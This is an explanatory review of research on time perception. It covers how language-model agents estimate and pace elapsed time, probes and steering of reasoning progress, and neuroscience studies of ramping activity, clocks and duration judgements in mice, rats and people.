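When told how long to work, Astra missed the requested time by a typical factor of only 1.18, but its forecasts of its own running time were off by a factor of 2.9. This difference doesn't necessarily show decoupling, because the two tasks need different information. A clock helps an agent stop on time but doesn't help it predict how much work a task requires.

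One of Fable's runs shows how much an agent can depend on the clock. Fable was asked to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds, but it thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then wrote that it was checking to pace itself against the requested 1.25 minutes, and it answered after 15 minutes. It had counted from its first clock reading, as it usually did.

### Text length and time pressure

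Wang, Bai and colleagues take a more favourable view of models' sense of time. They propose that models treat tokens as units of time. To test this, the researchers showed six models 300 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. In the conditions without timestamps, they told the models that the same model had written both answers at a constant speed. In the conditions with misleading timestamps, the shorter answer had the longer recorded time and was the correct choice. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the two models in each group.

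| Information in the prompt | Small models (7B and 8B) | Large models (70B and 72B) | Reasoning models (32B and 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.8, 79.7 | 83.8, 91.3 | 87.9, 91.5 |
| A hint that time is proportional to tokens | 71.2, 83.0 | 84.5, 93.2 | 92.3, 94.8 |
| Token counts | 92.7, 99.4 | 99.9, 99.9 | 100, 100 |
| Consistent timestamps | 76.8, 80.9 | 93.5, 96.6 | 99.2, 99.3 |
| Misleading timestamps | 26.8, 47.7 | 74.0, 82.5 | 98.0, 99.2 |
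| Misleading timestamps and token counts | 12.9, 16.3 | 40.1, 48.8 | 94.3, 99.1 |

The models associate longer text with more time. The small models kept doing so even when recorded times contradicted it, while the reasoning models almost always followed the timestamps. But all of them were judging finished transcripts, which a person could do by counting words and subtracting timestamps, so success doesn't require a model to track the time it spends on its own output.

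Wang, Bai and colleagues also tested how models behave under time pressure. When a question included a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now", answers were shorter by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science, with little or no loss of accuracy. They call this temporal empathy, but acknowledge a simpler explanation, that "quick" and "brief" are closely associated in language. A model could have learned to give short answers to hurried people without representing how long any answer takes.

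In another test, four models had to find a bomb in a grid within 300 simulated seconds. Each token of reasoning used up time, and the prompt showed the seconds remaining at every step. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran down, but their output stayed about the same length in a version with a treasure and no time limit. Overall, all four models wrote 6% to 21% more per step with the bomb than with the treasure. The two models that wrote less as time ran down may have been responding to the number in the prompt, so the result is not evidence of an internal timer.

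### Illusions of duration

People misjudge durations in systematic ways. An unexpected picture in a series of similar ones seems to stay on the screen longer than the others, and an empty evening seems longer than a busy one. If models made the same errors, they might appear to share part of the mechanism that causes these errors in people.

Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested this with 6,684 pairs of short stories based on five such illusions. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. The question was either which evening felt longer to Emily or which story felt longer to read. Sixty people judged a smaller set of 250 pairs and showed the expected effects in 7 of the 10 combinations of illusion and perspective. Fourteen models showed the same effects, but on average chose the expected story 17 percentage points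 more often than people did.

These results are better evidence that the models know about people than that they have a timing mechanism. The model has to predict how long an evening would feel to a character, and human writing often describes time as passing slowly for people who are bored and quickly for people who are busy. The human participants did not live through the evenings either, so their answers may partly reflect beliefs about time, as Bao and Srikumar note. The models' effects could be stronger because the models give the typical answer every time, but noise in the human answers could also explain the difference.

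Two further checks count against the simplest versions of this explanation. Removing words that name or evaluate the key difference left three illusions largely unchanged, so the models weren't just matching those words. Qwen3-32B mentioned psychological research or a named theory in 39% of its reasoning on the smaller set, but it chose the expected story about equally often whether or not it did. Neither check rules out that the models relied on more general knowledge of how people describe time.

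An illusion in a model's own timing would be more informative, but even that could mislead. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable tended to work too long when asked for a short time and to stop early when asked for a long one. This resembles Vierordt's law, the human tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Their much simpler explanation is that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long.

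Researchers could look for a timing mechanism by having a model write passages of equal length but different content, then asking it which contained more tokens. If the model made a consistent error that human writing about time would not predict, and the error changed when researchers altered an internal count, it would be hard to explain as imitation of human writing.

### Testing for an internal time

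These four studies show that models often report durations inaccurately, especially without time cues. None of them examined activations or established that a model internally represents a different duration from the one it reports. The errors are therefore not yet evidence of decoupling.

The closest work on activations concerns progress, the share of the reasoning already complete. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to place each token in one of ten equal stages. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On much longer reasoning, it was right only 21.2% of the time. They caution that the probe may partly detect a token's position and the usual length of such texts. They also trained models to state their progress as a percentage. The best model was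 off by an average of 16 percentage points in mathematics, compared with about 25 for always stating 50%. They did not test whether the stated percentage depends on the information the probe detects.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, found a direction that predicted progress in two DeepSeek-R1 models and added it to the activations while the models reasoned. On a seating problem, one model finished after 806 tokens of reasoning with this intervention, but had not finished after 2,048 without it. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a steering vector that switches models between slow and fast thinking.

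The work by Eisenstadt and colleagues is evidence that researchers can change a model's pacing from inside, but not that they changed its sense of progress. They added their vector at the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. Adding the same vector at every step gives some words a nearly constant advantage, and these could be words that end an argument. Because the change comes after all the attention layers, it can affect later tokens only through the words it produces. The method is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a report of duration depends on the same signal.

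A better experiment would start with the number of tokens since the task began, which a network could encode. Researchers would put unrelated text of varying length before the task, so that a probe for this count could not succeed by reading the position in the context. They would then tell the model to write about 1,000 tokens, with no clock or visible counter, and interrupt it at 500.

At that point, the researchers would raise the encoded count from 500 to 800, in a layer that later positions can read, and run two continuations from the same altered state. In one, the model would state how many tokens it has written and how many seconds it has been working. In the other, it would keep writing, and the researchers would record where it stops. They would ask for the report before the model writes anything more, because otherwise a change in pacing would alter the text, which could affect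 the report. Swapping in activations from other texts at the same count would control for differences in content.

If pacing depends on the count, the model should stop after about 200 more tokens instead of 500. If the model's report depends on the same count, the stated number of tokens should rise to about 800, and the stated seconds should rise in proportion if the model converts tokens into time at an assumed speed. A change in pacing without a change in the report would be half of a double dissociation. If the stated seconds depended only on the description of the task, and not on the count or any other internal signal of elapsed work, they would be a learned guess.

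## Elapsed time in mouse cortex that had been read as prediction

A language model has to work out elapsed time from text, while a brain runs in real time, so any neural activity that keeps changing after an event carries some information about how long ago the event was. Neuroscientists have sometimes mistaken such activity for something else. In *ramping*, for example, a neuron's activity rises gradually before an expected event, so many researchers have interpreted it as anticipation. That interpretation fits *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors.

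Garrett, Manavi and colleagues (2020), in *Experience shapes activity dynamics and stimulus coding of VIP inhibitory cells*, found ramps in the activity of VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, in the visual cortex of mice that watched for a change in a stream of images, one every 0.75 seconds. The ramps were strong with images the mice had seen thousands of times, and they kept rising when the team left an image out. Garrett and colleagues compared them to anticipatory signals but noted that a pure prediction of when the image would appear should peak at that moment, and these ramps continued past it.

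When stimuli come at regular intervals, the time since the last one and the time until the next always add up to the same interval, so a ramp in a neuron's activity could track either. If stimuli come every 1.5 seconds, the neuron's activity one second into the gap could equally reflect the second that has passed or the half second that remains.

### Regular and irregular intervals

Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, separated the two readings by varying the intervals. Working in Farzaneh Najafi's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, they showed mice a striped pattern and played a tone at the same time, both for 0.2 seconds, followed by a grey screen and silence. The mice had no task and received no reward. They used a microscope to record individual neurons containing a protein that glows more brightly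 when the cell is active.

The team recorded from the visual cortex in five mice and from the parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses, in another five. They recorded 18,904 visual neurons and 14,835 parietal neurons. These totals cover many sessions on the same patches of tissue, so many cells were probably counted more than once.

Each mouse went through three stages in the same order:

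- In five sessions, the intervals varied at random between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The mice had never met the stimuli before, in a regular sequence or otherwise.
- In the next 10 to 15 sessions, blocks with a fixed interval of 1.5 seconds alternated with "jittered" blocks, where the interval again varied between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. In both kinds of block, the team set 4% of the intervals to exactly 0.5 or 2.5 seconds, so that a stimulus in a fixed block occasionally came early or late.
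- In the last 10 to 20 sessions, blocks of 1-second intervals alternated with blocks of 2-second intervals.

| Comparison | What the prediction account implies | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| New mice, random intervals | No ramps, since the mice have had no regular timing to learn | Ramps in the first session |
| Fixed and jittered blocks | Stronger ramps in fixed blocks | Nearly identical ramps |
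| Early and late stimuli | Stronger responses in fixed blocks, where they are surprising | Indistinguishable responses |
| Switch between 1 and 2 seconds | An error signal that fades as the mouse learns the new interval | An immediate change that mostly persists |

The late stimuli provide the most direct test, because a gap of 2.5 seconds is physically the same in both kinds of block and only the expectation differs. Huang and colleagues trained a linear decoder, the equivalent of a probe, to identify the kind of block from the activity around these gaps, and it did no better than chance. That result is modest evidence on its own, because a session of about 2,000 stimuli contained only about 20 late ones in each kind of block. But the responses averaged over all sessions also matched, and the team found no consistent difference even in the first ten unusual intervals, when the surprise should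 have been greatest.

The switch from 1 to 2 seconds is less decisive evidence. On the first long interval, the ramps continued past when the stimulus had been due, which looks like a reaction to its absence. They did the same on later trials, when a 2-second gap should no longer have been surprising. But a mouse that learned the new interval in a single trial could also produce this result, and the team compared fixed and jittered blocks partly to address that possibility.

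Random intervals don't remove all expectation either. If a stimulus is equally likely at any time from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, the chance that it comes within the next 0.2 seconds rises from 10% at 0.5 seconds to 50% at 2.1 seconds, provided it hasn't come yet. A mouse that knew the range could therefore show ramping activity that reflects real anticipation.

Two findings count against this explanation. The ramps were visible within about 20 stimuli in the visual cortex and about 30 in the parietal cortex, which left little time to learn the range. When the team later used intervals of 3 to 7.5 seconds, activity in the visual cortex rose for about 4 seconds and then levelled off, whereas expectation based on those intervals would be low for the first 3 seconds and then keep growing until the stimulus came.

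Georgia Tech's *A Neuroscientist Went Looking for Prediction. She Found Time Instead* reports that the ramps were present even in the first few trials. The recordings are too noisy to show that, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ramps might be absent at first and develop over a few stimuli.

### How recovery from suppression encodes time

Huang and colleagues explain the ramps as an after-effect of the previous stimulus, which excites some neurons and suppresses others. Activity then drifts back toward its usual level, falling in the excited neurons and rising in the suppressed ones. The rise looks like a build-up to the next stimulus but would happen whether or not another stimulus followed. The next stimulus resets the neurons, and the process starts again.

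Neurons also recover at different speeds, and this makes the group informative about time. In a simplified version, a suppressed neuron's activity t seconds after the stimulus is

activity = 1 − D × e^(−t/τ),

where 1 is the usual level, D is the depth of the suppression and τ is the neuron's time constant. After τ seconds, the neuron has made up about 63% of the loss. The table compares a fast and a slow neuron, both of which the stimulus has silenced completely (D = 1).

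| Seconds since the stimulus | Fast neuron (τ = 0.5 s) | Slow neuron (τ = 2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Each pair of values occurs at only one time. The fast neuron better distinguishes 0.25 seconds from 0.5, because its activity changes by 0.24 between them and the slow neuron's by only 0.10. Between 2 and 4 seconds, the fast neuron's activity hardly changes, while the slow neuron's still rises by 0.23.

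A pair of neurons can also give the right time when either neuron alone would give the wrong one. Suppose the next stimulus suppresses both only half as deeply (D = 0.5). One second later, the slow neuron's activity is 0.70. After a full suppression it would take 2.4 seconds to reach that level, so an estimate from this neuron alone would be more than twice the true time. But the weaker suppression halves both neurons' shortfalls from their usual level, so the ratio of the fast neuron's shortfall to the slow one's is still 0.22, its value at one second for any depth of suppression. Neuroscientists call information that many neurons carry jointly a *population code*. Depth did vary in these data, as the stimuli had smaller effects in blocks of short intervals, perhaps because the neurons had not fully recovered from the previous stimulus.

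The recovery account explains the results in the first table without assuming that the mice learned the intervals. A longer gap allows more recovery, so activity changes on the first trial after a switch. Regularity makes no difference, because recovery depends only on what has already happened. When the team sorted the random intervals by length, the average responses followed the same course until the next stimulus interrupted them.

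The account does not cover about 37% of the neurons, which fitted neither pattern well and do not appear in the main figures. Many of these had a second response about 0.4 seconds after the stimulus began, so their later ramps may not be a simple recovery from suppression. Their responses were also similar in fixed and jittered blocks.

Experience also has some effect on ramping. Among the neurons the team could classify, the share with upward ramps grew over the three stages from 31% to 44% in the visual cortex and from 8% to 30% in the parietal cortex. The intervals changed along with the mice's experience, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either. Huang and colleagues suggest that the growth reflects slow changes in how strongly the circuits respond to repeated stimuli. Something similar could reconcile their account with the earlier finding that VIP cells ramp between familiar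 images. Garrett and colleagues found that familiar images suppressed most VIP cells and new ones excited them. Familiarity may therefore determine whether the cells have any suppression to recover from, without the cells learning when the next image is due.

### Reading the time from the recordings

To test whether the activity carried information about elapsed time, Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell apart pairs of moments, each about 0.07 seconds long. The paper charts the accuracy for every pair but gives no overall figure. All the groups of neurons did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Excited neurons gave the best accuracy soon after the stimulus, while suppressed neurons were more even across the interval and improved slightly toward its end. Combining the two gave clearly better accuracy than either alone, even though the team reduced each group's activity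 to the same number of dimensions.

Successful decoding means little by itself because, as the team acknowledges, a decoder can extract time from any signal that changes steadily. The accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the classifiers worked on averages of three trials, which are less noisy than the single interval an animal would have to judge. The methods section also describes the averaging as coming before the split into training and test data. If so, the same trial could contribute to both, which would inflate the accuracy.

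The decoding also used 2-second intervals from the last stage, when the mice had already had at least 15 sessions. Najafi writes in Nautilus that even mice without experience of predictable stimuli represented time. The evidence for this is indirect. New mice had similar ramps, and their neural activity followed a common path after each stimulus, so a decoder would very probably work on them too.

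### Prediction in other areas and tasks

Independent recordings support the account of the visual cortex. Nitzan and Buzsáki (2025), in *Diversity of omission responses to visual images across brain-wide regions*, analysed electrode recordings from mice doing an image-change task like the one Garrett and colleagues used. Across nearly 29,000 neurons in the visual cortex, activity kept rising when an image was omitted, with no change at the time the image was due. Electrodes detect spikes directly, so slow calcium signals can't have produced these ramps. The neurons that ramped also gave the most accurate estimates of the time within the gap. Nitzan and Buzsáki attribute the ramps to rebound and possibly to temporal expectation, but they could not separate the two explanations because the images came at regular intervals.

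In the same mice, by contrast, some neurons in the hippocampus and a few other areas outside the visual cortex became suddenly more active at about the time the missing image should have appeared, as a prediction error would. This also happened when the mice watched the images again with no reward available, so at least some brain areas can respond this way without a reward.

Research on hearing supports prediction more strongly. Peters, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex*, played mice a sound every 0.2 seconds and left some out at random. In one part of the temporal association area, a higher auditory region, 96% of the cells became more active during the omission, compared with 27% in the primary auditory region. Activity began to rise when the missing sound was due, and a second omission immediately after the first produced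 another timed rise, which smooth recovery from the last sound would not do. The mice were listening passively, and their pupils widened within 0.11 seconds of the omission. But the response kept rising until the next sound, which Peters and colleagues say does not fit a simple prediction or prediction error. They suggest an error that accumulates over time.

Learned sequences can also affect the visual cortex. Knudstrup, Martinez and Gavornik (2025), in *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, showed mice a sequence of images for four days, then kept one image on the screen when the next was due. After training, the response peaked when the missing image should have appeared. Huang and colleagues object that, besides changing the timing, such a test violates expectations about which image appears and how long it lasts. The objection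 limits the comparison between the two studies, but the result is still evidence that passive mice learned something about a sequence.

These studies all preceded the one from Najafi's laboratory, so they aren't replies to it. Even responses to omissions can be interpreted in different ways. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (2020) calls them perhaps the most compelling example of a prediction error, but notes that if the brain computed an error by subtracting its prediction from its input, a missing stimulus would give a negative number, and neurons can't fire at a negative rate.

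Najafi still believes the brain makes predictions, according to Georgia Tech. Her team's result concerns the timing of stimuli, in the upper layers of two cortical areas, while mice watch passively. It does not rule out prediction elsewhere, or in the same areas during tasks that reward good timing. Her lab is now studying mice that have to pay attention to time.

### Whether the mice use the signal

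The mice in the ramping study did not report how much time had passed, and nothing they did depended on it. Elapsed time is an internal quantity in these two areas, but the study does not show that it drives behaviour. A quantity can be decodable, look predictive and arise without learning even when its role in behaviour is unknown.

Nitzan and Buzsáki did find that their mice ran more slowly after a missing image, starting about half a second after it was due. Some part of the brain must have registered that the image was late, but not necessarily by using the ramps in the visual cortex. The signal could at least as plausibly have come from the hippocampus, which responded abruptly. To test whether the ramps matter, researchers would need to speed up or slow down the neurons' recovery in animals that are judging or producing durations, and see whether the animals' timing shifts with it.

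## Judged duration, anticipation and waiting in animals and people

Rats and mice can't state a duration in seconds, but researchers can train them to judge one and compare the judgement with their brain activity. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments* (2015), Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues played rats two brief tones 0.6 to 2.4 seconds apart. A rat earned water by putting its nose in the left port if the gap was longer than 1.5 seconds and in the right port if it was shorter. These rats had a reason to keep track of time, unlike the mice in the ramping study, which watched passively.

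The team recorded 433 neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, and used a decoder to estimate elapsed time from their activity. The rats almost never misjudged the shortest and longest gaps, but they judged a gap of 1.62 seconds as long on some trials and short on others. Decoded time ran faster on the trials they judged long, and since the gap was the same on all these trials, the difference must have arisen inside the rats.

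Video of the rats is evidence against explaining this by habitual movements that the rats use to pass the time and the neurons follow. Frames taken just before the second tone were worse than the neurons at separating long gaps from short ones, and information about the judgement appeared in the neurons 0.2 to 0.4 seconds before it appeared on video. It is harder to rule out that the neurons may reflect the decision itself. About 57% of them fired more for either short or long gaps, and their average activity resembled the chance that each choice would earn water at that moment. Activity in such neurons would be further along on trials judged long even if the rat favoured "long" for a reason unrelated to time.

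When Gouvêa and colleagues suppressed activity in the striatum with the drug muscimol, the rats became less than half as sensitive to duration in their judgements but otherwise performed the task normally. So the rats need the striatum to judge duration well, but it may not be the part of the brain that tracks time. The team acknowledges that the drug may have affected reward processing or the rats' memory of which port meant "long".

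### Speeding up and slowing down the signal

A slow clock should make less time seem to have passed, so it should shift judgements toward "short" as well as make them less reliable. A fast clock should shift them toward "long". To test this, Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) cooled or warmed the striatum of rats doing the same kind of task (*Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*).

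*Time in the basal ganglia* (Soares, 2017), a thesis that includes work published in *Science* with Bassam Atallah and Joseph Paton, describes a similar experiment in mice. The team used light to activate or inhibit neurons in the substantia nigra that send dopamine to the striatum.

Yang, Inagaki and colleagues (2025) studied timed actions rather than judgements in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*. Mice heard a cue, followed by an unmarked delay of 1 to 3 seconds. Their first lick after the delay earned a reward, but licking early ended the trial. The team briefly silenced part of the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, or inhibited striatal neurons that carry D1 dopamine receptors.

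| Intervention | Change in timing | Little or no consistent change |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the striatum by up to 5.1 °C | More gaps judged short | Path and time course of the movement to the port |
| Warming the striatum by 1.5 °C | More gaps judged long | Path and time course of the movement to the port |
| Activating dopamine neurons | 50% point 140 ms later | Response times; judgements on the next trial |
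| Inhibiting dopamine neurons | 50% point 68 ms earlier | Response times; judgements on the next trial |
| Silencing premotor cortex for 0.6 s | Licks 0.47 s later | Lick times when the silencing came before the cue |
| Inhibiting striatal D1 neurons for 0.6 s | Licks 1.0 s later, and more trials without a lick | Lick times when the inhibition came before the cue |

The 50% point is the gap that an animal is equally likely to judge long or short.

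When Monteiro and colleagues cooled the striatum, all 11 rats judged gaps "short" more often. In anaesthetised rats, cooling stretched the neurons' responses in time and warming compressed them, while both lowered baseline firing. Since cooling and warming moved judgements in opposite directions, the drop in firing can't explain the shift. The main weakness is that the team measured the stretching under anaesthesia, not while rats were judging gaps. The rats may also have made movements too slight to detect during the gap, and these could have slowed along with the neurons.

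The Simons Foundation's *Dopamine Cells Influence Our Perception of Time* (2017) explains that earlier studies of dopamine and timing used drugs, and that their results are hard to interpret because dopamine also affects motivation. Soares's team had the same problem when it suppressed dopamine neurons for a whole session. The mice judged gaps less well but also tended to do fewer trials (115 instead of 177). Using light to manipulate the neurons on a random minority of trials avoids most of this confound. Light alone had no effect in control mice, and activating dopamine neurons in a neighbouring region, the ventral tegmental area, did not shift judgements.

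The team also measured natural variation in these neurons. The 50% point differed by about 340 ms between the trials with the weakest dopamine responses to the second tone and those with the strongest. The two interventions together covered a range of only 208 ms. Either the light imitated natural activity imperfectly, or part of the natural relationship comes from something that affects both dopamine and judgement.

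Yang and colleagues compare silencing the cortex to pausing a timer, and inhibiting the striatal neurons to rewinding it. Silencing the cortex delayed licks by a little less than the silencing lasted. Inhibiting the striatal neurons for 0.6 seconds delayed them by a full second, as if the timer had also lost 0.4 seconds of earlier progress. The recordings are consistent with this comparison. After the cortex had been silenced, activity in both areas quickly returned to about its earlier level and resumed its rise, but after striatal inhibition it resumed from a lower level. Striatal activity also still carried information about the upcoming lick time while the cortex was silent. The team concludes that the striatum, perhaps with other areas below the cortex, builds up the timing signal from input from the cortex.

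This signal may track the fraction of the wait that has passed rather than the number of seconds. In about two thirds of the premotor neurons, the pattern of activity stretched or shrank to fit the time of the lick. The midpoint of the pattern therefore marks half the wait, whether that took half a second or a second and a half. Soares describes similar stretching in the striatum of rats that pressed a lever for rewards at fixed intervals between 12 and 60 seconds. An animal could time its actions well with such a signal, but to judge an absolute duration it would also need to know how fast the signal was running.

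Whether a neuron's activity rises or falls is also a poor guide to what the neuron does. Bruce, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary cognitive roles for D2-MSNs and D1-MSNs during interval timing*, trained mice to move from one port to another if no reward had come after 6 seconds. Striatal neurons with D2 dopamine receptors tended to become more active over the interval and those with D1 receptors less active, yet inhibiting either kind made the mice switch later. The cerebellum is also involved in timing. *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats* reports that inhibiting cerebellar output changed when rats made self-timed actions and made the timing less consistent.

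### A test for a shared clock

These experiments tested either judged durations or timed actions, so they can't show whether both depend on the same clock. A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose a signal in the brain starts at 1 and decays as

signal = e^(−t/τ),

where τ is normally 10 seconds. A decoder suited to this signal computes

estimated time = −10 × ln(signal).

After 5 seconds the signal is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and the decoder gives 5 seconds. If an intervention raises τ to 12.5, the signal after 5 seconds is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and the same decoder gives 4 seconds. Every estimate falls to 80% of the true time.

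Suppose the animal uses this estimate both to judge durations and to anticipate food that comes after 5 seconds. It will judge a 5-second interval to be 4 seconds long, and it will start looking for food when its estimate reaches 5 seconds, which takes 6.25 seconds. The same factor makes the judgement too short (5 × 0.8 = 4) and the action too late (5 / 0.8 = 6.25). A change in only one readout produces only one of these errors.

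| Change | Judgement of a 5-second interval | Time at which the animal looks for food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 s | 5 s |
| Slower clock (τ = 12.5 s) | 4 s | 6.25 s |
| Readout for judgement scaled by 0.8 | 4 s | 5 s |
| Readout for anticipation scaled by 0.8 | 5 s | 6.25 s |

Interventions that produced the last two rows would form a double dissociation between judgement and anticipation, even though both still relied on one clock.

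Researchers also have to distinguish a change in speed from a constant error. If an intervention lowers the signal's starting level to 0.9 but leaves τ unchanged, the decoder adds about 1.05 seconds to every estimate, so 5 seconds becomes 6.05 and 10 becomes 11.05. A slower clock would give 4 and 8. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing durations that are far apart. The judgement tasks above had a single boundary at 1.5 seconds, where a slower clock and a constant delay have similar effects, so the evidence for a change in speed comes mainly from the neural recordings.

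The animal could also move its boundary between short and long gaps. A mouse that sets the boundary at 1.64 seconds will make nearly the same choices as one whose clock runs 9% slow. Soares prefers the clock explanation because of how the dopamine neurons responded to the second tone. They responded more strongly when the tone was more surprising, and the tone became less surprising as the gap grew longer. If a mouse's clock runs slow, the tone seems to come early, so the neurons should respond more strongly and the mouse should tend to judge the gap short. The team found this pattern, which a moved boundary wouldn't explain. But the pattern came from trials with natural dopamine activity, so a moved boundary could still explain the effect of the light.

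Learning can completely hide a change in clock speed. If an animal first learns when food arrives while τ is 12.5, it will associate food with an estimate of 4 seconds and still look for it at the right time. To reveal the change, an intervention therefore has to start after learning and end before the animal can adjust. Stimulating on a randomly chosen minority of trials helps with this.

Even a perfect match between the two errors would not prove that there is only one clock, because cooling or dopamine could slow two clocks equally. A mismatch is more informative, because it shows that at least one step in the two processes is separate.

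Cooling the striatum made gaps seem shorter, and inhibiting its D1 neurons made licks later. Both effects are in the direction expected from a shared clock, but they come from different species and different interventions. Soares's experiments come closest to measuring judgement and anticipation together. Her mice responded faster after longer gaps, probably because they increasingly expected the second tone, so their response times partly reflect anticipation. Changing dopamine shifted their judgements but had no consistent effect on response times. This suggests that only judgement changed, although a clock running 9% slow would alter the mice's expectations only slightly, and response times may be too crude to show it.

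### From a duration to a category

If a boundary can move while the clock stays the same, the brain might represent the duration and the boundary in different places. Centanino, Fortunato and Bueti (2026), in *Neuronal populations across the cortex underlie discrete, categorical, and subjective representations*, looked for these separate representations with a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Participants sorted brief visual stimuli into categories by duration.

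In parietal and premotor cortex and the rear of the supplementary motor area, different populations of neurons responded most strongly to different durations, and together they covered all the durations shown. Further forward, in the front of the supplementary motor area, the inferior frontal cortex and the anterior insula, the durations that drew the strongest responses clustered around the average and correlated with the boundary that participants used.

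The clustering alone could reflect the range of stimuli, whose average is a natural place for a boundary. The correlation with participants' boundaries is better evidence that these areas represent something subjective. Centanino and colleagues conclude that the cortex processes duration in a hierarchy, from separate durations to categories. If so, a change in the later areas could alter a person's judgements without changing the earlier representation, which would be a change of readout. Brain scans can't establish this, because the preferences in the frontal areas could either set the boundary or follow from it.

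### Explicit and implicit timing

Psychologists distinguish *explicit timing*, in which a person gives or compares durations, from *implicit timing*, in which a person uses a duration to do something else, such as preparing for an event. For example, a listener uses explicit timing to say which of two songs was longer, while a singer uses implicit timing to come in at the right moment after a pause without thinking about how long it lasts.

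*Implicit, Predictive Timing Draws upon the Same Scalar Representation of Time* (Piras and Coull, 2011) compared explicit and implicit timing with intervals of 200, 600 and 1,400 milliseconds. In the explicit task, people said whether two intervals were equal. In the implicit task, they pressed a key as soon as a target appeared after a cue. The target came after a familiar interval on 60% of trials, and people responded fastest when it came at about the expected time.

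Piras and Coull asked whether errors in both tasks grew with duration, as human timing errors usually do. A typical error of 10%, for example, would be 20 milliseconds for the shortest interval and 140 for the longest. Variability did grow with duration in both tasks, and subjective time increased linearly with real time. They conclude that both tasks use the same internal representation of time. Variability was greater in the implicit task for the two longer intervals, which they attribute to the tasks using that representation differently.

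The shared pattern is weak evidence for a shared clock, because two separate clocks could both have errors that grow with duration. Different people did the two tasks, so the study can't show whether a person whose clock runs fast in one task also has a fast clock in the other. The choice of test intervals also favoured the result, because Piras and Coull spaced them more widely around longer durations and could only measure a threshold at one of the tested intervals. Earlier studies that compared individuals on explicit and implicit timing of movements found no significant correlation, though noise in the measures could have hidden one.

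Research on Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, is stronger evidence for some separation. *Older adults preserve accuracy but not precision* (Gallego Hiroyasu and Yotsumoto, 2020) reports Mioni and colleagues' finding that patients underestimated durations but had intact implicit timing. In the model above, a changed readout for judgement would produce this pattern.

A slow shared clock could also produce this result if patients learned the interval for the implicit task during the session, because they would learn it with the same slow clock and could then anticipate the event correctly. The result is hard to reconcile with Soares's mice, in which *inhibiting* dopamine neurons made gaps seem longer. A disease that develops over years may affect timing differently from a brief burst of light, but dopamine evidently doesn't speed up or slow down a clock in any simple way.

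Gallego Hiroyasu and Yotsumoto also cite Droit-Volet and Coull, who found that five-year-olds did as well as adults at implicit timing but were more variable at explicit timing. Like the Parkinson's result, this is one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a group with impaired implicit timing and intact explicit timing. Without such a group, the result may only show that explicit tasks are harder, since they demand more memory and attention.

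Their own study used rhythms to try to reduce those demands. They asked 15 younger and 15 older adults whether a series of five beeps was regular. The older group noticed irregularities only when beeps were off by about 52 milliseconds, compared with 40 for the younger group. In the implicit task, both groups listened for unusually short beeps and responded to them more slowly when the rhythm was irregular. The older adults kept their accuracy in the implicit task, but their performance was noisier in both tasks, so age did not affect explicit timing alone.

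Another approach is to test whether timing an action biases later judgements of duration. In *No aftereffect of motor duration production on auditory duration perception*, 16 people judged the length of tones lasting 0.2 to 2 seconds, and their judgements showed no aftereffect of having produced durations themselves. An aftereffect would be likely if producing and hearing a duration used the same duration-selective neurons and those neurons adapted with repetition. Its absence counts against shared neurons of this kind, but not against a shared clock that doesn't adapt.

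### Waiting for a reward

A person's internal clock could also affect how long they are willing to wait. If the clock runs fast, a delay feels longer, so a later reward should seem less worthwhile. Some earlier studies found that people with faster clocks were less patient, but their participants chose between imaginary rewards, such as $50 now or $100 in six years.

George, Moll and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, tested the idea in a registered report, a format in which researchers commit to their plan before collecting data. They recruited 226 people online and measured:

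- clock speed, as the average error when people pressed a key to mark the end of a requested interval
- clock precision, as the spread of those responses relative to their average
- patience with real delays, in a game where people chose between 2 to 8 points after 1 second and 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds
- patience with imaginary delays, in a survey of 12 choices.

Neither measure of the clock was clearly related to either measure of patience. The table gives the correlations with impatience and their 90% confidence intervals.

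| | Real delays | Imaginary delays |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (error in produced interval) | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Clock precision (relative spread) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |

People with fast clocks press too early, which gives a negative error. If they were also less patient, the correlations in the top row would be negative, but the larger of the two, for imaginary delays, is positive. George and colleagues conclude that any true association is small, since all four intervals lie within ±0.24. Their planned limit was stricter, at ±0.15, and none of the four intervals falls within it.

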